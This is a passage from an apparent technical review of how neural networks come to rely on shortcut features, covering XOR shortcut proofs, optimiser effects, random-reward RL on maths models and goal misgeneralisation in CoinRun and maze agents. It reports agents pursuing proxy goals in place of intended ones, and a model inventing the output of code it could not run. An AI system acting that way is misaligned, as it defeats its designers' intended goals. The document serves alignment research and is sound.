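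Their condition treats the two strengths as unknowns, so a developer can use it to predict the winner only if the strengths can be measured. Such measurements can fail to separate availability from predictive value. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a measure of a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the label. The measure can also miss a shortcut that the network learns after another one.

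### A proof for a simple shortcut

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the competition between features through a whole training run without assuming that the network's internal features stay nearly fixed. Each training example is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same (the exclusive or, or XOR, rule). Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise. SGD trains both layers of a two-layer ReLU network from small random weights.

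The proof divides training into three phases. In the first, which is very short, each hidden unit's weight on the third number takes the same sign as the unit's readout, so every unit pushes the output in the direction the shortcut indicates.

In the second phase, the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule grow by a similar factor at each step, but the shortcut weights also receive a constant push that is larger by a factor of roughly √d, or about 10 when the list has 100 numbers. The XOR rule falls behind because the third number correlates with the label from the start, while the first two numbers help a hidden unit predict the label only to the extent that it already combines them. Nothing is suppressing the XOR rule yet. By the end of this phase, the third number alone determines the network's answer on nearly all inputs.

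The third phase lasts for most of training. The network is already confident on the examples where the shortcut is right, so the shortcut weights grow more slowly. As this confidence increases, the updates to the XOR weights shrink exponentially. As d grows, the final network's accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and zero on examples where it disagrees. Without the shortcut, roughly the same amount of data would have been enough for the network to learn the XOR rule.

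The theorem requires small starting weights, large batches and a sufficiently wide network. It also requires exceptions to the shortcut to be very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d as the lists get longer. The first two phases do not need this last condition, but the third does, because exceptions push back against the shortcut. If q is the probability that the network gives to the label indicated by the shortcut, the net push on the shortcut weights is proportional to

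(1 − λ)(1 − q) − λq = 1 − λ − q

The first term comes from examples where the shortcut is right, and it shrinks as the network gives the shortcut's answer a higher probability. The second comes from the exceptions and grows as that probability rises. They balance when q = 1 − λ, so if a tenth of the examples are exceptions, the shortcut stops growing once the network gives its answer a probability of 90 per cent. The remaining error can then train the XOR rule.

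In simulations with lists of 100 numbers and a network of ten hidden units, several units learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps when λ was large enough. The network also kept the shortcut, with some units specialising in it and others in the XOR rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that this split is why retraining only the last layer can repair image classifiers such as those of Kirichenko and colleagues.

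LaBonte and Muthukumar also calculated how long the XOR rule would take to overtake the shortcut in an idealised model of a single unit. They measured training time as the number of steps times the step size. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, their formula gives about 13 units of time when 10 per cent of examples are exceptions, 59 when 1 per cent are, and 404 when 0.1 per cent are. A small share of exceptions may therefore be enough for the rule to win in principle, but not within a training run of practical length. They have not proved that a full network behaves this way when λ is constant.

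### The effect of the optimiser

These results assume plain gradient descent or SGD, but developers usually train language models with other optimisers. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, long the default, rescales the step for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4, splits the update to each weight matrix into independent directions and makes the step in each about the same size, so a strong pattern no longer receives a larger update than a weak one.

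Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Muon in the linear network described earlier. All the patterns grow together as t² until each is complete, and the weaker ones finish first because they have less far to grow. Earlier researchers had argued that Adam and Muon therefore rely less than SGD on spurious features. The new experiments show that whether they do depends on the data.

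In one experiment, a small image network learned to classify handwritten digits, each with one bright pixel added at a position that depended on the digit. Both the handwriting and the pixel predicted the label perfectly. Test images in which the pixel indicated a different digit from the handwriting showed which feature the network relied on. The network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting for much of training and still favoured it at the end. The network trained with Muon began relying on the pixel earlier and relied mostly on it by the end. On digits without the pixel, the SGD network's best accuracy during training was also higher than that of the Muon or Adam network.

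The advantage passed from SGD to Muon as the pixel got brighter. SGD favours the stronger feature, which helps only when that feature is the handwriting. Muon learns both at a similar rate, so it does better than SGD when the spurious pixel is stronger. The results also show that "simple" needs a careful definition. A person would call one pixel simpler than a handwritten digit, but a faint pixel has a weaker effect on the network's input, and SGD learned it later.

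Throughout training, a linear decoder could recover both the digit and the pixel from the network's last hidden layer. Only their relative influence changed, as in the bird classifiers.

These experiments were small, and each took minutes on a single graphics processor. In a separate test, a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned to count around a cycle in steps of different sizes. It generalised to a step size absent from training when trained with SGD, but not with Muon. SGD lost this advantage when the transformer was given layer normalisation or feed-forward layers, both standard in language models. It is therefore hard to predict from the optimiser alone which features would win in a large model.

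### From labels to rewards

For the agent that moves left or right, the policy gradient gives the same growth law as before, except that p(1 − p) times the difference in reward replaces the error. Here p is the probability of the better move. Early leads therefore still compound. Starvation also still occurs, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the agent becomes confident.

The difference appears when a network is confidently wrong. If it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, cross-entropy training on labels applies a factor of 0.99, close to the maximum. The policy gradient applies 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, because the agent rarely tries the correct answer and so rarely receives the reward for it.

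This weakens the correction that comes from exceptions. Suppose that an agent earns 1 for the correct move, follows a shortcut with probability q and meets exceptions to it a fraction λ of the time. The expected push on the shortcut is now proportional to

(1 − 2λ) × q(1 − q)

When 10 per cent of examples are exceptions to the shortcut, training on labels stops strengthening it at q = 0.9. Training on rewards still strengthens it at that point, with a push of 0.07, and the push stays positive until the agent follows the shortcut every time. The push on a feature that is always right falls from 0.09 at q = 0.9 to 0.01 at q = 0.99. In this simplified model, exceptions therefore do less to favour the intended feature when the network learns from rewards than when it learns from labels, unless the training algorithm makes the agent keep exploring.

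Starting strengths also matter when developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, because the model has already learned many features from text. In the last row of the earlier table, a feature that began ten times stronger kept most of the influence although its rival had the higher s. A feature that earlier training made strong could win in the same way, even if another would have won had training started from random weights.

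An agent's behavior also changes its training data, whereas the examples in these supervised experiments came from a fixed source. Suppose some levels have a second coin behind the starting point. An agent that has learned to run right will rarely find it, so it will rarely encounter cases where following the coin earns more than running to the wall. Another agent might improve until it reaches later levels where the coin and the wall are far apart, and then encounter exceptions it had never seen. In reinforcement learning, λ can therefore rise or fall during training, depending partly on which feature the agent already relies on more.

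## What is reinforced when the reward carries no information?

A reward drawn at random gives no feature any credit on average, but training on one can still change a model a great deal. In the best-known experiment, Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) randomly rewarded a language model's answers to maths problems. A habit the model already had became more common, and its score on a standard maths test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Researchers disagree about why the score rose.

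### Zero on average

Suppose an agent can move left or right, and a coin flip decides its reward. Both moves then earn 0.5 on average in every situation, so the expected gradient is zero on every weight.

A random reward lies at one end of a scale. Suppose that an automatic checker mistakenly rewards a share a of the wrong answers and fails to reward a share b of the correct ones. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a, so the difference between them is

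J = 1 − a − b

A perfect checker has a J of 1. For a checker that reverses 40 per cent of its verdicts, J is 0.2, and learning is slower but still goes in the right direction. For a coin flip, a and b are both 0.5, so J is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of imperfect checkers. In one of them, a model's maths score rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent even though the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions. The model reached 75.9 per cent with accurate rewards and did not learn with half the rewards reversed.

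### Why a real run drifts

Shao and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common policy-gradient method for language models. The model writes a group of 16 answers to each problem. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If eight of the 16 answers happen to earn a reward, their advantages are +1 and the others' are −1. The update makes eight arbitrary answers more likely and eight less likely, so it slightly reinforces any habit that is more common among the rewarded eight. As with the free-level readout, nothing corrects this, and a run of limited length can drift far from its starting point. The fact that most of the rewarded answers are correct can't explain why random rewards help, because the penalised answers are correct just as often.

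Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the updates strong even when rewards are rare. If only one answer in the group earns a reward, its advantage is about 3.9, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.26. Shao and colleagues tried a reward probability of 0.001, at which only about one group in each batch of 64 contains any reward. Accuracy fluctuated randomly for a while but still rose substantially. When the probability was zero, accuracy did not change.

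Random pushes can also make a policy's probabilities more or less concentrated, because equal and opposite pushes don't change probabilities by equal and opposite amounts. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated this effect in a simplified two-action model. On average, training on random rewards makes the probabilities more concentrated if the likelier action has a probability below 0.824, and less concentrated above it.

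Clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, adds a more systematic bias. GRPO makes several updates from each batch of answers, so after the first update the model's probabilities differ from those it had when it wrote the answers. To keep the model from moving too far, clipping ignores upward pushes on a token (a word or word fragment) whose probability has risen above 1.2 times its old value, and downward pushes on one whose probability has fallen below 0.8 times its old value.

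With a random reward, updates that raise an output's probability and updates that lower it balance on average while the probability stays within the algorithm's limits. Once it passes the upper limit, the algorithm ignores updates that would raise it further, so the remaining updates tend to bring it back down. Below the lower limit, the algorithm ignores updates that would lower it further, so the probability tends to recover.

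These limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore never push this token down, but it can push it up if its probability falls below 0.68. A token with an old probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so a small change can take it past either limit. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore shifts probability towards whatever the model was already likely to write. In their runs, the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

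Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same tendency in a problem without language, where an agent chose between two actions with the same average reward. GRPO favoured whichever action was more likely at the start, while a plain policy gradient did not.

### A maths model and its coding habit

Shao and colleagues trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo2 families. They mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, which scored 49.4 per cent on the 500-problem MATH-500 test before the new training. The table lists the five rewards they compared and the resulting gains.

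| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | its final answer is right | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | chance selects it, with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | it puts a final answer in the required box | 13.8 |

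Only the random reward was independent of what the model wrote. The reward for wrong answers still carried some information, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones and the model had to state a readable answer to get any reward.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Answers with code were correct 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers in words alone. During training with the random reward, the share of answers with code gradually rose to 95.6 per cent.

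The coding habit cannot account for the whole gain. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracies, the rise in code use to 95.6 per cent would have lifted the score to about 59 per cent, a gain of only 10 points. This estimate is rough because the problems on which the model switched to code may have been easier or harder than the rest.

Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly by forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The format reward no longer helped when they gave it only to answers without Python. However, the reward for wrong answers still produced the same gain on MATH-500 when they excluded Python. Other habits must therefore have contributed. One candidate is avoiding repetition, since a reward for that alone also improved the score.

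The Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed level or got worse under random rewards. Most of them never wrote code. One version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, but it was right only 21 per cent of the time when it did and 40 per cent when it didn't, so strengthening that habit was unlikely to help.

### Does clipping cause the gain?

If clipping strengthened the coding habit, the effect should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues removed clipping from the algorithm in some runs. In others, they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch and clipping never took effect. On average, accuracy did not improve in these runs. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, and the runs that simply removed clipping varied so much that some reached high accuracy anyway. Shao and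 colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of their paper, from June 2025, but they present clipping as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model, training problems and main settings. Clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. They calculated that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that the correction was too small to carry a useful signal.

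The size comparison alone is not conclusive evidence against clipping. Under a random reward, the ordinary part is noise that keeps changing direction, so its total effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. A push 17 times smaller that always pointed the same way would match it after about 290 (17²) updates. Chen and colleagues' training runs are stronger evidence against clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain. The model's probability did consistently become more concentrated with clipping and more spread out without it.

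Oertell and colleagues got a different result on the same model. Two algorithms designed to follow the true policy gradient left accuracy flat under random rewards, while GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. The two algorithms differed from GRPO in more than clipping, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's original training data contained the test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer test, Qwen completed no problems exactly and answered 2 per cent correctly. On this account,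 random rewards led the model to retrieve memorised answers.

To test this, Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems with random numbers. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, whereas random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues had found a similar pattern on AIME, a math competition. Random rewards raised the score by 10.2 points on the 2024 edition, but most of the benefit vanished on the 2025 edition, which was written after the models' training data ended.

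This is good evidence that the gains were not a general improvement in mathematical ability, but weaker evidence that the model was recalling specific answers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which memorised answers could not explain. It stopped writing code when they reworded the problems, so it may have learned methods tied to familiar wording. The arithmetic problems also differed in kind from MATH-500, so writing code may have helped less on them.

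*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the retrieval mechanism to particular layers of the network. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as having leaked into the model's training data, so its results can't independently show that leaked questions caused the gains.

The starting score may have been misleadingly low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the chat template, the standard formatting around each question, and that much of the apparent gain from training only brought it up to that level. Shao and colleagues raised its score from 49.4 to 68.8 per cent without training by adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed what a better prompt achieves without training. If a model starts well below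 what it can already do, random drift may also be more likely to raise its score than to lower it.

### Do stronger models benefit more?

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already answer most of the training problems correctly. They observed gains in a stronger Llama model, which its developers had trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, before training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain in the same way, although Shao and colleagues had reported a delayed gain for it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also no longer improved reliably when Chen and colleagues trained it on harder problems.

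These results show that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but they do not rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

Their theoretical argument compares the credit that correct answers receive under random rewards with the credit they would receive under accurate ones. If c of the G answers in a group are correct, random rewards reduce the correct answers' total credit by c(G − c)/G on average. For 16 answers, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The loss also varies less when more answers are correct, which helps explain why stronger models train more smoothly. However, c(G − c)/G is also the total credit that correct answers would receive under accurate rewards, so under random rewards they receive zero credit on average, however strong the model is. The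 argument therefore explains why random rewards disrupt a strong model less, but not why its accuracy rises.

### Growth without credit

Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved, since the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Whichever explanation is right, code-style answers became much more common even though the random reward never favoured them. Clipping or chance may have driven the rise, and its effect on accuracy depended on whether answering in code suited the model. These are measurements of behaviour, so they do not show whether any particular feature became more active or gained a stronger readout.

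An informative reward can override such a habit. When Shao and colleagues rewarded correct answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B first wrote more code and then less, as its reasoning in words improved. Code use rose in much the same way under rewards that did not measure correctness, so the early rise would have been a poor guide to what the correct reward favoured.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with spurious rewards as a control. This control could also help separate features that a reward strengthens from those that would have grown anyway. It would need to be run with several random seeds, because individual runs can move in opposite directions.

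## Which goals do game-playing agents learn from an ambiguous reward?

When two goals earn the same reward in training, a game-playing agent can learn either one or a mixture of both. Agents whose training differs only in its random seed can learn different goals. In the first experiments of this kind, agents usually learned the unintended goal. Adding some training levels in which the goals conflict can reverse that result, but the number needed depends on the game.

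### Four games with two possible goals

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of each game, always with a correct reward. They then tested the agents on levels where the intended goal and a likely substitute no longer coincided.

| Game and reward | Training levels | Test levels | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun: reach the coin | Coin always at the far right | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right end and generally ignored the coin |
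| Cheese maze: reach the cheese | Cheese always in the top-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top-right corner |
| Line maze: reach a yellow diagonal line | Line anywhere | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Keys and chests: open chests, using one key for each | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

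An agent that runs right will sometimes hit a misplaced coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects overstates the coin's influence. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) compared a trained agent with a script that cycled randomly through three rightward moves. The script got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels and the trained agent in 59.13 per cent, a gap that may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin may have kept some influence in their networks.

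Unlike the wall in CoinRun, the keys help to earn the reward. In the training levels, chests outnumbered keys two to one. Every key could open a chest, so picking up a key raised the long-run reward and the policy gradient credited the action directly. In the test levels, keys outnumbered chests two to one, so half the keys were useless. The agent collected the surplus keys anyway. It occasionally spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen.

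In a contrasting case from Shah and colleagues, training did contain the information needed to separate the goals. The agent earned 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Shields gave no reward but protected it from monsters, and a collision with a shielded agent destroyed both the monster and the shield. One agent trained on attempts of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples.

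The agent trained on short attempts behaved in a way that lay between the two goals, collecting somewhat more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step attempts. An agent trained on 100-step attempts, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to the 200-step agent. Although apples had earned rewards throughout the short attempts and shields never had, the agent trained on them did not learn when shields stopped being useful.

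### When does the unintended goal win?

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new levels. Otherwise the agent tends to memorise sequences of moves, and in a new level it fails at everything instead of competently pursuing the wrong goal. Second, some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the test. An agent that scored well in training must have pursued something that correlated with reward there. If it competently pursues the same thing in the test and scores badly, that correlation must no longer hold.

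These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because they do not determine which of the two goals the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn the proxy when that is easier, either because the network extracts the proxy's features more readily or because the agent encounters the proxy more often than the reward.

Their own results show that the outcome can change while the conditions still hold. When they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agents ignored it far less often. Moving right still led to the coin in at least 98 per cent of levels, so both conditions still held. Placing the coin at random in more levels helped further. Similarly, when Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, their agent learned to collect coins wherever they appeared.

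The left-or-right agent from earlier sections suggests how so few exceptions could be enough. Suppose the coin and wall readouts have both reached 3. In ordinary levels, the score s is 6, so the agent is confident, and these levels push the wall's readout up by only 0.98 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0024. When the coin and wall are on opposite sides, the two features cancel and the agent is undecided. These levels push the wall's readout down by 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. The downward push is larger, so training weakens the wall feature while it continues to strengthen the coin feature.

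The result depends on the coin feature growing alongside the wall feature. If the wall's readout had reached 6 while the coin's was still near zero, the agent would almost always run to the wall in the exceptions too. The exceptions' downward push on the wall feature would then be only about 0.00005, and training would continue to strengthen it.

In the cheese maze, agents needed more variation before they stopped relying on location. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a square region in the top-right corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. Larger regions improved the results, but the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese at much smaller sizes.

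### Colour, shape and the random seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific reason why agents in the line maze seemed to favour colour over shape than colour being easier to extract. They first noticed that the network received a shrunken image of the screen, in which the line vanished about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. In many test levels, the agent could not have chosen the red line because it could not see it.

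Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined both the starting weights and the training levels, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. In the original test, with a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When they made the line green instead of red, many of the same agents went to the line and others still went to the gem. Most agents remained just as competent at navigating.

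The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can earn full reward by detecting a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. A green line does not appear in the red channel. According to Ramanauskas and Şimşek, agents that had learned to use the red channel went to the yellow gem, and agents that had learned to use the green channel preferred the green line. Both objects appear in the green channel, so agents using that channel may have chosen the line for its familiar shape.

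By this reasoning, a red line should have split the agents too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to the mazes' background textures, whose colours are unevenly distributed across the channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers of these agents preferred each, although many had no strong preference.

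The channel account leaves much unexplained. An agent's choice between green and red lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, which was less than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only one channel shows the line. They expected these agents to generalise correctly, but when tested with a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain.

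They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million attempts. Of the 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained only a few agents would probably never see such a case. Consistent behaviour across seeds can also be misleading. In the first experiment, most agents made the same choice when the line was red, and only the green line revealed that they relied on different features.

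### Several goals in one network

Examining a trained agent's internals shows that it can keep both competing goals after training. Mini and colleagues studied a network trained on mazes where the cheese was somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. Besides editing the channels that track the cheese, they compared the network's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. They made a similar top-right vector by comparing activations in a maze where a path reached the extreme top-right corner with those in a maze where it did not.

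The agent's choice was recorded in 100 mazes, at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Subtracting the cheese vector from the activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and adding the top-right vector made it more likely to head for the corner. Making both edits at once produced both effects, which suggests that the two influences are at least partly separate. Adding the cheese vector did not noticeably strengthen the agent's attraction to the cheese, nor did subtracting the top-right vector noticeably weaken its tendency to go to the corner.

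Training may have reinforced both influences because each improved the reward in a way the other could not. Heading for the corner brought the agent close to the cheese in every training maze, but the agent needed the cheese's exact position for the last few steps. Other agents from the same series fit this explanation. Those trained with the cheese confined to a single corner square, or to a two-by-two region, did not pursue cheese outside the corner area. For them, the corner alone predicted the reward almost perfectly, so the cheese's position added little or nothing.

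The network also represented the cheese redundantly. To measure how well an edit redirected the agent, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per step, of moving straight towards a chosen square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave only 0.695. The agent was harder to direct to squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the corner still influenced it after the edits.

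Other evidence was weaker. Replacing the eleven channels' values with values from a random maze changed the agent's action probabilities by 1.26 per cent on average across all squares, compared with 0.88 per cent when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent respectively. The cheese channels therefore respond to the cheese's location, but they also carry other information that affects the agent's moves.

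### A goal or a bundle of habits?

An agent that runs right and jumps at obstacles behaves as if its goal were to move right, but a few fixed habits would produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues used a random script that had no representation of a goal, and it collected nearly as many coins as the trained agent. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation does not depend on which explanation is correct, because it concerns only behaviour.

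Langosco and colleagues use a stricter test. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing a reward with how probable it would be if the agent were a "device", a fixed rule that turns an observation into a move. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07.

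This demonstration is not conclusive for trained networks. Langosco and colleagues generated the paths by rule instead of recording them from a network. Each device could respond only to the type of square directly in front of it, so the comparison excluded richer habits, such as jumping whenever a monster approaches. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

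A better test of the possibilities is a situation where they predict different behaviour. The CoinRun network had two outputs, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The training algorithm used the critic's estimates to calculate the advantage. These estimates were highest at the end wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there or come back, but the trained agent passed through and kept moving right in all 114 cases.

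The actor and critic shared most of their early layers and learned from the same rewards, but came to depend on different unrewarded features. The critic does not choose moves, so its high value estimate at the wall is not evidence that the agent was trying to reach the wall.

The maze network is harder to describe as a set of fixed habits. Changing one activation could send the agent by a suitable route to a place it would not otherwise have visited, so part of the network must turn a represented location into directions. But the agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even when Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it, which is all that would matter to an efficient planner. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may have changed the network's representation of the maze and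 left its tendency to seek cheese intact.

The evidence therefore supports the view that the agent has features that steer it towards particular objects or places, with an influence that depends on the surroundings. This is enough to establish that training can give a feature lasting influence over competent behaviour even if the reward never measured that feature. The evidence does not show that the agent has a single goal it would pursue by any available means, so saying that it "wants to reach the corner" implies some predictions that nobody has tested.

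### Training on the levels where the proxy fails

Whichever description is right, a designer can discourage the unintended behaviour by training on levels where it fails. Those levels are hard to find without knowing the proxy in advance. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing levels by the agent's regret, which is the best return any policy could achieve in a level minus the return the agent achieves.

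Their formal setting has a true goal and a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than some amount C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

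Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that training stops at some policy within ε of the best possible average. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so

average loss in training ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

If α is no larger than ε, this policy counts as good enough. For example, if distinguishing levels make up 1 per cent of training, it loses at most 0.01 on average. In deployment, such a policy can lose more than βC. The theorem shows that training to this standard can produce such a policy, but not how likely that is. The likelihood depends on which features the network learns most readily.

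Minimax regret replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimize this worst-case regret. In the main version of the setting, the policy can observe the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy with a worst-case regret of at most ε also has an average regret of at most ε in any deployment mix. If the agent cannot observe the whole level, even the best policy may have some regret, which weakens the guarantee.

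The guarantee follows almost directly from the objective, since a policy that does nearly as well as possible in every level must also do so in the distinguishing ones. But gradient descent may not find such a policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three grid worlds. In the first, cheese usually lay in the top-left corner of a maze. In the second, it usually lay on a dish. The third was a version of keys and chests. The team varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison.

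Ordinary training failed in the corner and keys games until distinguishing levels reached about 10 per cent, while 1 per cent was enough in the dish game. The 2 per cent that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

They tested two approximations of the adversary. The simpler one sampled levels from the usual mix, kept those with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. The more advanced one also created new levels by making small random changes to these. Both usually increased the share of distinguishing levels. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced agents that generalised correctly when distinguishing levels made up just 1 per cent of the original mix, and some did so at lower shares.

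The trained agents did worse than the theory predicted in two cases. When distinguishing levels were very rare, the adversary seldom found one to repeat, and most methods failed once the share of these levels fell below some threshold. When the original mix contained none, the advanced method worked only if its random changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

The other difficulty was estimating regret. The practical estimator treated the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level as the best possible return. In keys and chests, an agent that spends its time on surplus keys may never achieve a high return in a level with few chests, so its estimated regret there is small. The advanced method did worse than ordinary training with this estimator. It generalised well in all three games, at every tested share above zero, when the best return was calculated exactly,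 but that calculation isn't available for most real tasks.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. If the designer had installed the faulty sensor that rewards touching the wall, an agent that ran past the coin to the wall would appear to have no regret, so the adversary would not select the levels that exposed the mistake.

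## How does natural selection treat correlated traits, and where does gradient descent differ?

Natural selection can strengthen a trait that does not help survival or reproduction if individuals with more of it also tend to have more of a useful trait. Geneticists call this a correlated response. The equation that predicts it has the same form as the formula for how a gradient step changes an unrewarded feature, but the features in a network are coupled by shared weights, while the traits in a population are coupled by inherited variation, and some of those associations are accidental. Selection also acts on the survival and reproduction of whole organisms, so it can favour a trait for delayed effects that a gradient calculation leaves out.

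### The Price equation and hitchhiking

Suppose that type i makes up a share qᵢ of a population and has the trait value zᵢ. Its relative fitness wᵢ is its average number of descendants divided by the average for the whole population, so its descendants make up a share wᵢqᵢ of the next generation. If they differ from their parents by Δzᵢ, the change in the mean trait is

Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) − Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

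This is the Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if fitter types tend to have higher trait values. E(wΔz) is the average change between parents and descendants, with more weight on parents that have more descendants. The equation only divides the total change into these two parts. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, emphasises that it requires no assumption about why some types are fitter.

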